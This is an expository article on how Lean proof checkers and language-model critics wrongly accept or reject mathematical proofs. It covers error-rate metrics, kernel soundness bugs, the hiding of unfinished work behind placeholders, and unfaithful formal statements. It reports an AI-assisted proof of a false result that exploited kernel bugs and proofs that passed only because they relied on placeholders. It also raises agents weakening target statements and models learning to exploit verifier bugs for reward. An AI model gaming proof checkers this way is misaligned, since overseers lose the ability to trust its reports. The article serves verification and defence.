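# False acceptance and false rejection when proof checkers and language-model critics judge mathematical proofs

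## The two kinds of checking and the two kinds of error

A mathematical proof derives a statement, the theorem, from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols and leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. A written proof is valid if every step follows from earlier steps or from correctly applied known results, and if any gaps are small enough for that reader to close. Until recently, checking a proof meant asking another mathematician to read it. Part of this work can now be done automatically in two ways. In the first, the proof is translated into a formal language and a program checks every inference. In the second, a language model is given the proof as written and asked whether it is right. Either method can accept an invalid proof, which is a false acceptance, or reject a valid one, which is a false rejection.

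### Formal proofs, Lean and critics

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that it is done by a computer program, called a proof checker. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians.

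Lean's logic treats each proposition as a type, roughly a class of objects, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. A person or a model writes short commands called tactics, which build the proof object, and a small program called the kernel checks that the object has the right type. In *Lean*, their MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare this design to a cryptographic certificate because the search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable when a small independent program checks the result. They report that Lean's own kernel is about 8,000 lines of code.

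New proofs in Lean usually build on earlier results. They can cite Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a good part of graduate mathematics and some research topics.

People used to write formal proofs by hand, which was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In autoformalization, a model translates the paper into Lean code. The formal pipeline consists of autoformalization, the search for a formal proof that compiles, and the kernel's check. A formal statement or proof is faithful if it has the same mathematical content as the written one. The kernel checks only the Lean code, so it cannot detect a mistranslation.

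A critic is a language model that judges the written proof directly. Some critics give a verdict on each step. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of solutions to competition problems, critics say whether each step is correct, and a solution counts as correct only if every step is. Other critics grade the proof as a whole. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three models each give the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and it passes only if all three give it a passing mark.

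### One proof, checked twice

Here is a written proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n. So a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even.

And here is the same argument in Lean, adapted from the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* on the Lean website:

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ m, a = 2 * m

theorem sum_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
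    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨m, hm⟩, ⟨n, hn⟩ => ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Under the definition, a number is even if it is twice some number m. The theorem is that a + b is even, given the hypotheses `ha` and `hb` that a and b are even. The `match` line unpacks these hypotheses into a number m with the fact `hm` that a = 2m, and a number n with the fact `hn` that b = 2n. The last pair of brackets supplies m + n as the number whose double is a + b. The tactic `rw` then replaces a by 2m and b by 2n, multiplies out 2(m + n), and confirms that both sides are the same expression. The kernel checks the resulting object and accepts it.

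A critic gets only the three English sentences. It might note that m and n are separate numbers, confirm the algebra and judge the proof valid. It gives its reasons in prose, and no mechanical check confirms them.

Now change one letter:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2m and b = 2m for some whole number m. So a + b = 4m = 2(2m), which is even.

The theorem is still true, but this argument does not prove it, because it covers only the case where a and b are equal and leaves out sums such as 2 + 4.

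### Three questions a verdict may answer

"Is this proof right?" can mean at least three things, and the broken proof gives them different answers.

| Question | First proof | Broken proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the theorem true? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the argument as written valid? | Yes | No |
| Does the formal text pass the kernel? | Yes | Depends on the translation |

In the last entry, a line-by-line translation of the broken proof would have to show that b = 2m for the same m that works for a. The hypotheses do not imply this, so the Lean code would not compile. But in producing working code, a model may write m and n where the text has m twice, which gives the correct proof above. It could also skip the argument, since a built-in Lean command suggests a one-line proof of this kind of fact from Mathlib, according to a tutorial from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2024). The kernel would be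 right to accept either Lean proof, but this would establish the theorem without testing the original written argument.

The Lean reference manual makes a related distinction between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. Lean can determine only whether the proof is valid.

A failure to compile doesn't show that the written argument is wrong, either. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write proofs that paired each prose step with a Lean step. Some Lean steps failed because the mathematics was wrong. In one proof, the model claimed without justification that conjugating x by y leaves x unchanged, which is false in a general group. Others failed for purely formal reasons although the mathematics was right, and the team needed a second model to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

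Critics can also fail to separate whether a statement is true from whether its proof is valid. *QEDBENCH* (2026) included some false statements among its test problems. When a solver "proved" one of them by inventing algebraic facts, nearly every leading model that graded the result gave it 0.9 out of 1. Another problem asked for a proof of an equivalence that holds in only one direction, and DeepSeek-V3 took marks off for refusing to prove the false direction. These grades seem to reflect whether the text reached the requested conclusion, which differs from whether the conclusion is true and even more from whether the proof is valid. Checking only the final answer has a similar weakness because, as Pandit and colleagues note, models can reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

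Here, false acceptance and false rejection are errors in judging whether the written argument is valid. If a pipeline repairs the broken proof above and then accepts it, that is a false acceptance, even though the theorem is true and the kernel made no mistake.

### The two error rates

Suppose experts have sorted 1,000 proofs into 900 valid and 100 invalid, and a critic then judges them all. With invented counts:

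| | Critic passes | Critic fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Invalid proofs | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid proofs that the critic accepts, here 40/100 or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of valid proofs that it rejects, here 45/900 or 5%. The counts of errors are nearly equal, but the rates are far apart because there are nine times as many valid proofs as invalid ones.

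Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (855 + 60)/1,000, or 91.5%. That sounds respectable for a critic that misses two flawed proofs in every five. A program that passed everything without reading it would score 90%. The trouble is easy to see in symbols. Write A for the false acceptance rate, R for the false rejection rate and p for the share of proofs that are valid. Then

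accuracy = p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − A).

Accuracy depends little on A when p is close to 1, and little on R when p is close to 0. If the same critic judged 100 valid and 900 invalid proofs, its accuracy would drop to 63.5% even though A and R stayed the same.

Balanced accuracy removes p by giving valid and invalid proofs equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½(1 − R) + ½(1 − A) = 1 − (A + R)/2.

For the invented critic this is 77.5%, whatever the mix of proofs. A program that passes every proof has A = 1 and R = 0, so it gets 50%. A program that passes a fraction q of all proofs, chosen at random, also gets 50%, because A = q and R = 1 − q.

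The mix of correct and incorrect proofs is often lopsided. Of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 in *Hard2Verify*, only 4 were entirely correct. A critic that rejected all 72 would be 94% accurate but have a false rejection rate of 100%. Pandit and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, as do Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues for a set of Olympiad proofs, only about 30% of which earned full marks.

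Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a critic errs more by accepting invalid proofs or by rejecting valid ones. A critic with a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 40% would also score 77.5%, but it would be a very different tool. Reporting both rates is better. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), for instance, gives the accuracy of GPT-5.5 at its xhigh setting as 78.9% on valid proofs and 73.3% on invalid ones, so its false rejection rate is 21.1% and its false acceptance rate is 26.7%. Some benchmarks add a "balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the same two accuracies, which drops when one is much worse than the other. A reader can work out the two error rates from balanced accuracy and balanced F1 together, but not which is which.

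Error rates from different studies can be hard to compare, partly because the studies may use different standards of validity. Annotators for *Hard2Verify* marked a step wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake. In *LeanPRM*, a true but poorly justified step can be labelled an error even though it would be labelled correct in ProcessBench, an older benchmark. Rejecting the same step can therefore count as a false rejection in one study and a correct catch in another.

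The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per proof. If a critic wrongly flags 2% of valid steps, independently, and rejects any proof with a flagged step, it will reject about 18% of valid ten-step proofs.

The formal pipeline reaches no verdict on some proofs. A proof is unresolved if no translation compiles and nothing shows that the written argument is wrong. Coverage is the share of cases on which the pipeline reaches a verdict. If it receives 100 valid proofs, passes 60 and leaves 40 unresolved, counting the unresolved proofs as failures gives a false rejection rate of 40%. Leaving them out gives 0%, at a coverage of 60%. Researchers can defend either figure if they state which one they are reporting. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that check the work of AI agents, keeps missing decisions in the denominator and gives no credit for them. The same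 issue can arise with critics. The critic in Sun's *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) rejects a proof after five consecutive rounds without progress, so a rejection may mean only that the critic got stuck.

### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

In statistics, a "positive" is whatever a test is looking for. Some researchers think of a critic as looking for valid proofs and others as looking for errors, so they use "false positive" for opposite mistakes. Sun uses it for rejecting a valid proof. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to train models, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use it for rewarding an incorrect response. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) treats a proof that contains an error as the positive case, which matches Sun's usage.

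| Work | "False positive" | "False negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | False rejection | False acceptance |
| *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* | False rejection | False acceptance |
| Gupta and Joshi | False acceptance | False rejection |
| *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* | False acceptance | False rejection |

The meaning of "recall" also depends on which case counts as positive. Over whole proofs, recall is one minus the false acceptance rate if errors are the positive case, and one minus the false rejection rate if correct work is. The three-model system in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs, with 45 false acceptances and 76 false rejections. Its false acceptance rate is 45 divided by the number of proofs the human failed, and its false rejection rate is 76 divided by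 the number the human passed. Dividing both counts by 1,000 would incorrectly give rates of 4.5% and 7.6%.

### Supervising systems whose proofs people cannot check

Whether an error is a false acceptance or a false rejection matters most when no person is likely to catch it, and AI systems now write proofs that are too long or too hard for most people to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes how Anthropic asked the post's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, which the author's own machine ran out of memory trying to compile. In such cases people supervise the system mostly through a checker's verdict. A false acceptance lets a mistake into everything that builds on the theorem, and if developers train the system on those verdicts, it also rewards arguments that merely look right. A false rejection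 discards good work or sends it back to experts who have little time for it. Gupta and Joshi show that random errors multiply the training signal by 1 − A − R, where A is the false acceptance rate and R is the false rejection rate, so in that simple model a one-point increase in either rate has the same effect. Errors that a system can learn to trigger are worse. In the studies they survey, false acceptances of that kind could stall training or make it collapse, sometimes even when the checker's error rate was low at the start.

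## Soundness: what a checker's acceptance guarantees

A proof checker is sound if it accepts a proof of a formal statement only when that statement follows from the axioms. In Lean, soundness means that if the kernel accepts an object as a proof of a statement S, then S can be derived from the axioms by the rules of Lean's logic. Soundness does not guarantee that S means the same as the written theorem.

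A single gap can ruin this guarantee. Lean has a proposition called `False`, which should have no proof. Anyone with a proof of `False` could prove any other statement in one line, so people who look for kernel bugs try to build one.

Even a perfect kernel shows only that S follows from the axioms, which means little if the axioms contradict each other. Most mathematicians use the axioms of set theory known as ZFC as their foundation. Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent together with the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) start from this and prove a stronger result about second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. They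 show that a formula in this language has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in that slightly strengthened set theory.

### Testing Lean code that an AI system wrote

Xena's post sets out four questions to ask about a Lean project, particularly an AI-generated one. After the question of what the formal statement means, the other three are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. They break down into conditions that a reader can test:

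| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The code compiles | Build the whole project |
| No part is unfinished | Ask Lean which axioms the theorem uses |
| The proof uses only the standard axioms | Ask Lean which axioms the theorem uses |
| The code proves the stated theorem | Compare it with a separately written statement |
| The kernel is correct | Recheck the proof with independent kernels |

The number of these tests a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious attempts to mislead the user or exploit bugs. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs count as malicious under its definitions.

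Large projects can be hard to compile. To compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic. Old code can also stop compiling. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Xena's questions to the 26 Lean files behind a website that instances of an AI model write. Two of the files no longer compiled because Lean had changed since their publication. The mathematics in them was fine, but a reader using the current release could not have confirmed it.

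Code can compile with a hole in it. Lean users write `sorry` for a step they have not proved yet, and Lean then assumes the result. In this example the first theorem is false and the second relies on it:

```lean
theorem shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem headline : 5 = 2 + 2 := shortcut.symm

#print axioms headline
-- 'headline' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean gives a warning at `shortcut`, but the editor still shows blue double check marks next to `headline`. Those marks, which normally mean a theorem has a proof, don't cover unfinished work in earlier results. The last command exposes that work by listing every axiom behind the theorem, including `sorryAx`, which marks a placeholder for a missing proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI research agents, describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all from one model on one benchmark, for relying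 on such a placeholder.

For a finished proof, the list should contain at most three entries. `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal, `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice. Any other entry needs an explanation. For instance, `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof relies on the result of running compiled code, which the kernel has not checked. An author may also deliberately add an axiom in place of a published theorem that is too hard to formalize. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, doesn't rule this out but thinks that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

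The list of axioms a proof depends on can change even if the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland found eight theorems that had come to depend on `Classical.choice` under a new release, because Lean now proved a basic fact about numbers in a different way. All three standard axioms are harmless, so this mattered only because the site had promised proofs that don't use `Classical.choice`.

A harder problem is that Lean code can run programs while it compiles. Most of these programs are ordinary tactics, but one could also add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The tool `leanchecker` guards against this by rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel. For proofs that may be malicious, the manual recommends a stricter tool, comparator. A person first writes the intended statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it,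 replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that it proves the intended statement. The user also sets which axioms to permit and can add a second kernel, according to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows why these precautions are needed. Ilunga's team at the security firm Trail of Bits got blue check marks next to a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

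The remaining test is to have other programs check the same proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that since October 2026 a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, has been able to check a project with the official kernel and four others. The others include nanoda, a separate program written in Rust, and lean4lean, which closely follows the official kernel's design.

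The AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis went through nearly all of these checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the results as of 20 November, the day of the announcement. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library. Every module passed a second run through Lean's kernel, and nanoda accepted the full proof in under half an hour. Con-leche, another of the kernels that now come with Lean, also accepted the proof and confirmed that the five theorems matched a separate statement file. The comparator run was still going that evening. The project used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug Ilunga exploited, so the independent checks are stronger evidence than the clean build.

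### Kernel bug 14576

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false result. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has found a counterexample. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on July 28. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

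The bug affected nested inductive types, which are data types that occur inside another type in their own definition, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel failed to check one part of some of these definitions, and an error there could lead to a proof of `False`. De Moura calls this an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory, because the rules of the logic forbid the bad definition and the kernel didn't enforce them. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug because an earlier stage of Lean catches the mistake, but a program that bypassed that stage could. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejects this because an attacker has other ways around the earlier stage, and the kernel has to refuse bad proofs wherever they come from.

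More worryingly, the proof also passed nanoda. Kumar's repository had used a version of nanoda that was about a week old and contained an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had just fixed. The proof exploited both this bug and the one in the official kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. The Lean (2026) release notes for the kernel fix acknowledge that Comparator by itself offered no protection either, since it relied on the official kernel.

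The bug probably did not affect any accepted mathematics. De Moura's postmortem names only one false result, the Collatz disproof, which mathematicians never accepted. Nothing in the postmortem suggests that a genuine theorem depended on the bug, and a proof is unlikely to depend on it by accident. De Moura later reported that con-leche, which has been proved consistent, checks all of Mathlib. If any proof in Mathlib had depended on the bug, con-leche should have rejected it.

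Six days before fixing bug 14576, the developers closed another gap, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and according to the Lean (2026) notes on that release, such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used AI systems to search for more bugs, and by September he had found three further ways to prove `False`, two in the kernel and one in the software it runs on. All three required deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0.

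### Who checks the checker?

Hales's case for Lean begins with its logic. In 1901 Russell found that unrestricted talk of sets leads to contradiction when one considers the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Zermelo responded by choosing axioms that do not allow such sets, and Russell responded with type theory, in which the paradox cannot be written without a syntax error. Lean's logic descends from type theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates ZFC into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. A mathematician who trusts set theory therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's logic.

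This is convincing about the logic, but bug 14576 was a mistake in a program, not in the logic. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) attack the program in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that formal verification was supposed to end the regress of doubt, in which every check needs a further check, but doesn't. Someone who trusts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, then the particular compiler version behind the kernel, and so on. Citing the summer's bugs, they object to the claim on Lean's home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". They add that AI systems produce so many proofs that most flaws will go undetected, and that one undetected flaw in a formal system can undermine everything that builds on it.

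Lean's developers have responded mostly by building new checkers. Claude wrote one called con-leche and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, no mistake in con-leche's own code can make it accept a proof of `False`. A compiler bug still could, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The resulting kernel, con-ron, relies on a different compiler, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that the two compilers share a bug.

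The regress remains, because Con-leche's consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked that proof. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses, which is much better than trusting one. DeMillo and Lipton have a stronger point about scale. De Moura concedes that rechecking with external kernels does not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines, and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

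Not everyone who builds proof checkers is convinced by the extra kernels. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written two days after the fix, notes that soundness bugs have also turned up in Isabelle, another proof checker. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had just failed to catch one. The record since then is better, but mixed. Nanoda caught all the other kernel mistakes Selsam had found by August 1, according to de Moura's postmortem, but it accepted a bogus proof based on one of the September bugs. People built all of these proofs to expose bugs, not to offer them as mathematics, so Paulson's observation may still hold for proofs in real use.

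In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, teaching and using it, and that long mechanical verifications would never go through that process. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, agrees that acceptance is social but holds that they were wrong about where the process would lead. By 2026 mathematicians trusted the kernel to check proofs and argued about whether the formal statement was the right one. Adding kernels cannot settle that question, because comparing a formal statement with an informal one mechanically requires first formalizing the informal one, and that formalization would need checking too. At some point a person has to judge what a formula means, as *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues.

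Friedman (2026), in *Human skepticism and formal verification*, believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". For Friedman, proving something involves a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a skeptic who resists it, and Lean can serve as the skeptic. A reader who accepts the certificate without studying the argument has not been through that dialogue and, in Friedman's strict sense of "know", doesn't know that the theorem is true.

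That seems right, and it would be right even if the kernel never made a mistake, because the point is about what the reader knows. It applies just as well to someone who trusts a referee's report. The Lean certificate has the advantage that anyone can run the check again, although the largest proofs require a very large computer.

### How often the kernel is at fault

Estimating the kernel's own false acceptance rate would require a large sample of invalid formal proofs of the kind AI systems actually submit, and a way to recognize the ones the kernel accepted. Nobody appears to have done this. The bug hunts of 2026 produced a count of exploits but no sensible total to divide it by, because the hunters built each proof to defeat the kernel.

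The limited evidence suggests that soundness bugs cause a very small share of false acceptances. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few soundness bugs for many years, before AI models caused a short spike in 2026. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to. In December 2025, Rute likewise described AI systems exploiting quirks of Lean as rare so far. By contrast, in the audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all 19 relied on a placeholder, which requires no fault in the kernel and shows up in an axiom report. The audit covered only one model on one benchmark, so it doesn't establish the general rate. Still, most of the formal pipeline's false acceptances probably come from skipped tests and from formal statements that don't match the written claim.

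This could change if developers reward AI systems for getting proofs accepted, since finding a kernel bug could then help the systems earn that reward. The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* bets that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Either a kernel bug or a subtly wrong statement would win the bet.

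## Faithfulness: whether the checked text says what the written proof says

A sound kernel can still contribute to a false acceptance if the Lean code differs in content from the written proof. The formal theorem may be weaker than the one claimed, or a different theorem altogether. Even when the theorem matches, the argument may differ, as when a model repairs the broken proof about even numbers while translating it.

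A Lean proof of a paper's theorem can leave a false step in the paper's own argument unchecked. Suppose a paper argues that every number divisible by 4 is divisible by 8, that every number divisible by 8 is even, and therefore that every number divisible by 4 is even. The conclusion and the second step are true, but the first step is false, since 8 does not divide 4 or 12. A model asked for a Lean proof of the conclusion can write n = 4m = 2(2m) and never mention divisibility by 8. The kernel rightly accepts this proof, but neither of the paper's two steps has been checked. Anyone who later cites the first step on the grounds that the paper passed Lean will be citing a false claim.

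### Statements that are too strong or too weak

Xena's post gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. With the variables renamed, it is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. In Lean, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean accepts any well-formed statement, true or false, but no proof of it will compile. A valid proof of the theorem would fail against this statement, so the error can cause a false rejection or leave the proof unresolved, but it cannot cause a false acceptance. Adding the conditions 0 < x and 0 < y fixes the statement.

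A slip in the other direction, which weakens the theorem, is more dangerous. If the translator had written n = 3 in place of 3 ≤ n, the formal statement would cover only a case that mathematicians proved centuries before the general theorem. A proof of that case would pass the kernel, and a flawed proof of the full theorem could then be wrongly accepted.

| Formal statement | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
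| False | Fermat with zero allowed | No proof compiles, so a valid written proof fails or stays unresolved |
| True but weaker | Fermat for n = 3 only | A proof can compile although the written proof is invalid |
| Contradictory hypotheses | "Let x be a number with x < 0 and x > 0" | Any conclusion at all can compile |

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, ran into three false statements while formalizing statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model fitted to one sample will do on new data. They and an AI agent wrote about 30,000 lines of Lean in roughly 500 hours of supervised work. The AI had missed all three errors in several rounds of review. One statement needed a bound on N(ε)/N(2ε), where N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a set, but its hypotheses ensured only that these numbers are finite, which doesn't limit their ratio. In another, at least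 one of two conditions was supposed to hold, but for some parameter values neither does. The third used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve both rises and falls.

A sound kernel does not accept a proof of a false statement, and in these cases the agent kept reporting `sorry`, although Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of failure as the successful proof of a false statement and call it the most dangerous they met. The three statements therefore belong with the Fermat example. They blocked the work, and the agent responded with increasingly drastic rewrites. The team learned that the statements were false only when a person constructed counterexamples. It now recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and that the statement be rechecked if a `sorry` persists. This also seems wise because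 an agent that is free to edit its target could weaken it until something compiled, which would turn a blocked proof into a false acceptance.

### The OpenAI release of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models. About 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, so the two figures presumably count different things. For about 38 of the 290 (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

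OpenAI never claimed that it did. It offered the files only as Lean code that goes with the papers, and Xena's author has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. For instance, the main result of paper 194 is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

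The 13% is the share of cases in which a reader who saw Lean code would be wrong to infer that the main theorem had passed Lean. It is not a false acceptance rate, since nobody has shown that any of the 38 main theorems is wrong or badly proved. For the other 250 or so papers, Xena reports no reason to expect failures but warns that for many of them nobody has yet systematically compared the statements or run the other tests.

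OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formalization catches such errors, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

### How many definitions must a reader trust?

To check the Fermat statement, a reader needs to understand one line and know that ℕ includes 0. Other theorems use concepts that Mathlib does not yet define, so the reader has to check the new definitions too.

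The Hodge conjecture concerns which topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. According to Xena, a formal statement of it submitted to a DeepMind collection of conjectures relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. That code only specifies what the conjecture means and contains no proof of it. Mathlib lacks, among other things, the cycle class map, which assigns a topological class to each of the smaller shapes.

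The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The file containing the company Axiom Math's formal statement of the classification imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. A reader can ignore most of them, but the statement's meaning depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines, including the definitions of the sporadic groups. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

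The author considers the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement to be by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out errors that would make the statement false. In its usual form, the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition replaced one sporadic group with something else, the list would be missing a group, the statement would be false and no proof could compile. But a definition loose enough to add spurious entries would make the theorem weaker while leaving it true and provable. A successful proof is therefore no evidence against errors of that kind, and someone has to read the definitions to find them.

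### How often statements that compile are unfaithful

Measured rates run from about 2% to more than half, partly because the tests differ so much. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs no judge. If a problem has only one right answer but Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement is wrong. One problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formalizer dropped the condition that each child gets 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

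The team had three open-weight models formalize 626 competition-style problems. Across all runs, the test showed that 225 of the formal statements, or 6.1%, were unfaithful. In the main run, the provers found a proof for 46% of the statements and showed 5.4% to be unfaithful, so about 12% of the statements with a proof were shown to be unfaithful. That share was higher for harder problems. The test flagged 1.8% of problems for GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model.

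All of these are minimums, because the test misses an unfaithful statement if only one wrong answer satisfies it or if the provers, which were small models, fail to find the second proof.

Audits that look for every kind of defect produce much higher figures. One such audit of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, labeled 204 of 367 statements in the original release as wrong. Mei and Douglas (2026) use those labels in *Beyond LLM Judge*. They also applied their own method to RLM25, a set of 617 statements from research-level formalization projects. Experts reviewed the statements it flagged and found defects in 205, a third of the set. The defect came from the translation in 184 of these and from the source text in 21.

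An unfaithful statement can cause a false acceptance only if somebody proves it and the written proof is invalid, so these rates do not directly measure false acceptances. As the Fermat example shows, some unfaithful statements cannot be proved at all.

Asking a second model to compare the two versions catches most unfaithful statements, but not all. Lin and colleagues gave their 225 exposed statements to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both models called 187 of them unfaithful, and both called 17, or 7.6%, faithful. When the team told the models that two answers had passed Lean and asked why, both changed their verdicts on all 17. That question implied that the statements were unfaithful, so the new verdicts add little to the evidence from the two Lean proofs.

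### Numerical and vacuity checks

Mei and Douglas combine model judges with two mechanical checks, in a method they developed while formalizing the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference on special functions. One judge compares the Lean statement with the source directly. Another model translates the Lean back into English without seeing the comments, and a judge compares the translation with the source. A numerical check computes both sides of a formula at sample points. A vacuity check looks for statements with no content, for example by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and recompiling the proof. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses most likely contradict each other.

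The vacuity check caught an error that all the model judges missed. The source describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral in one quadrant of the plane, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean statement assumed a complete list of these zeros in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because the zeros include ones with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the proof compiled but established nothing about the zeros. The statement was rated faithful in both the direct comparison and the back-translation.

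The numerical check is good at a different job. One source problem concerns a function f that is smooth in the complex sense on and around the unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. It claims that some constant C satisfies

|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0)zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

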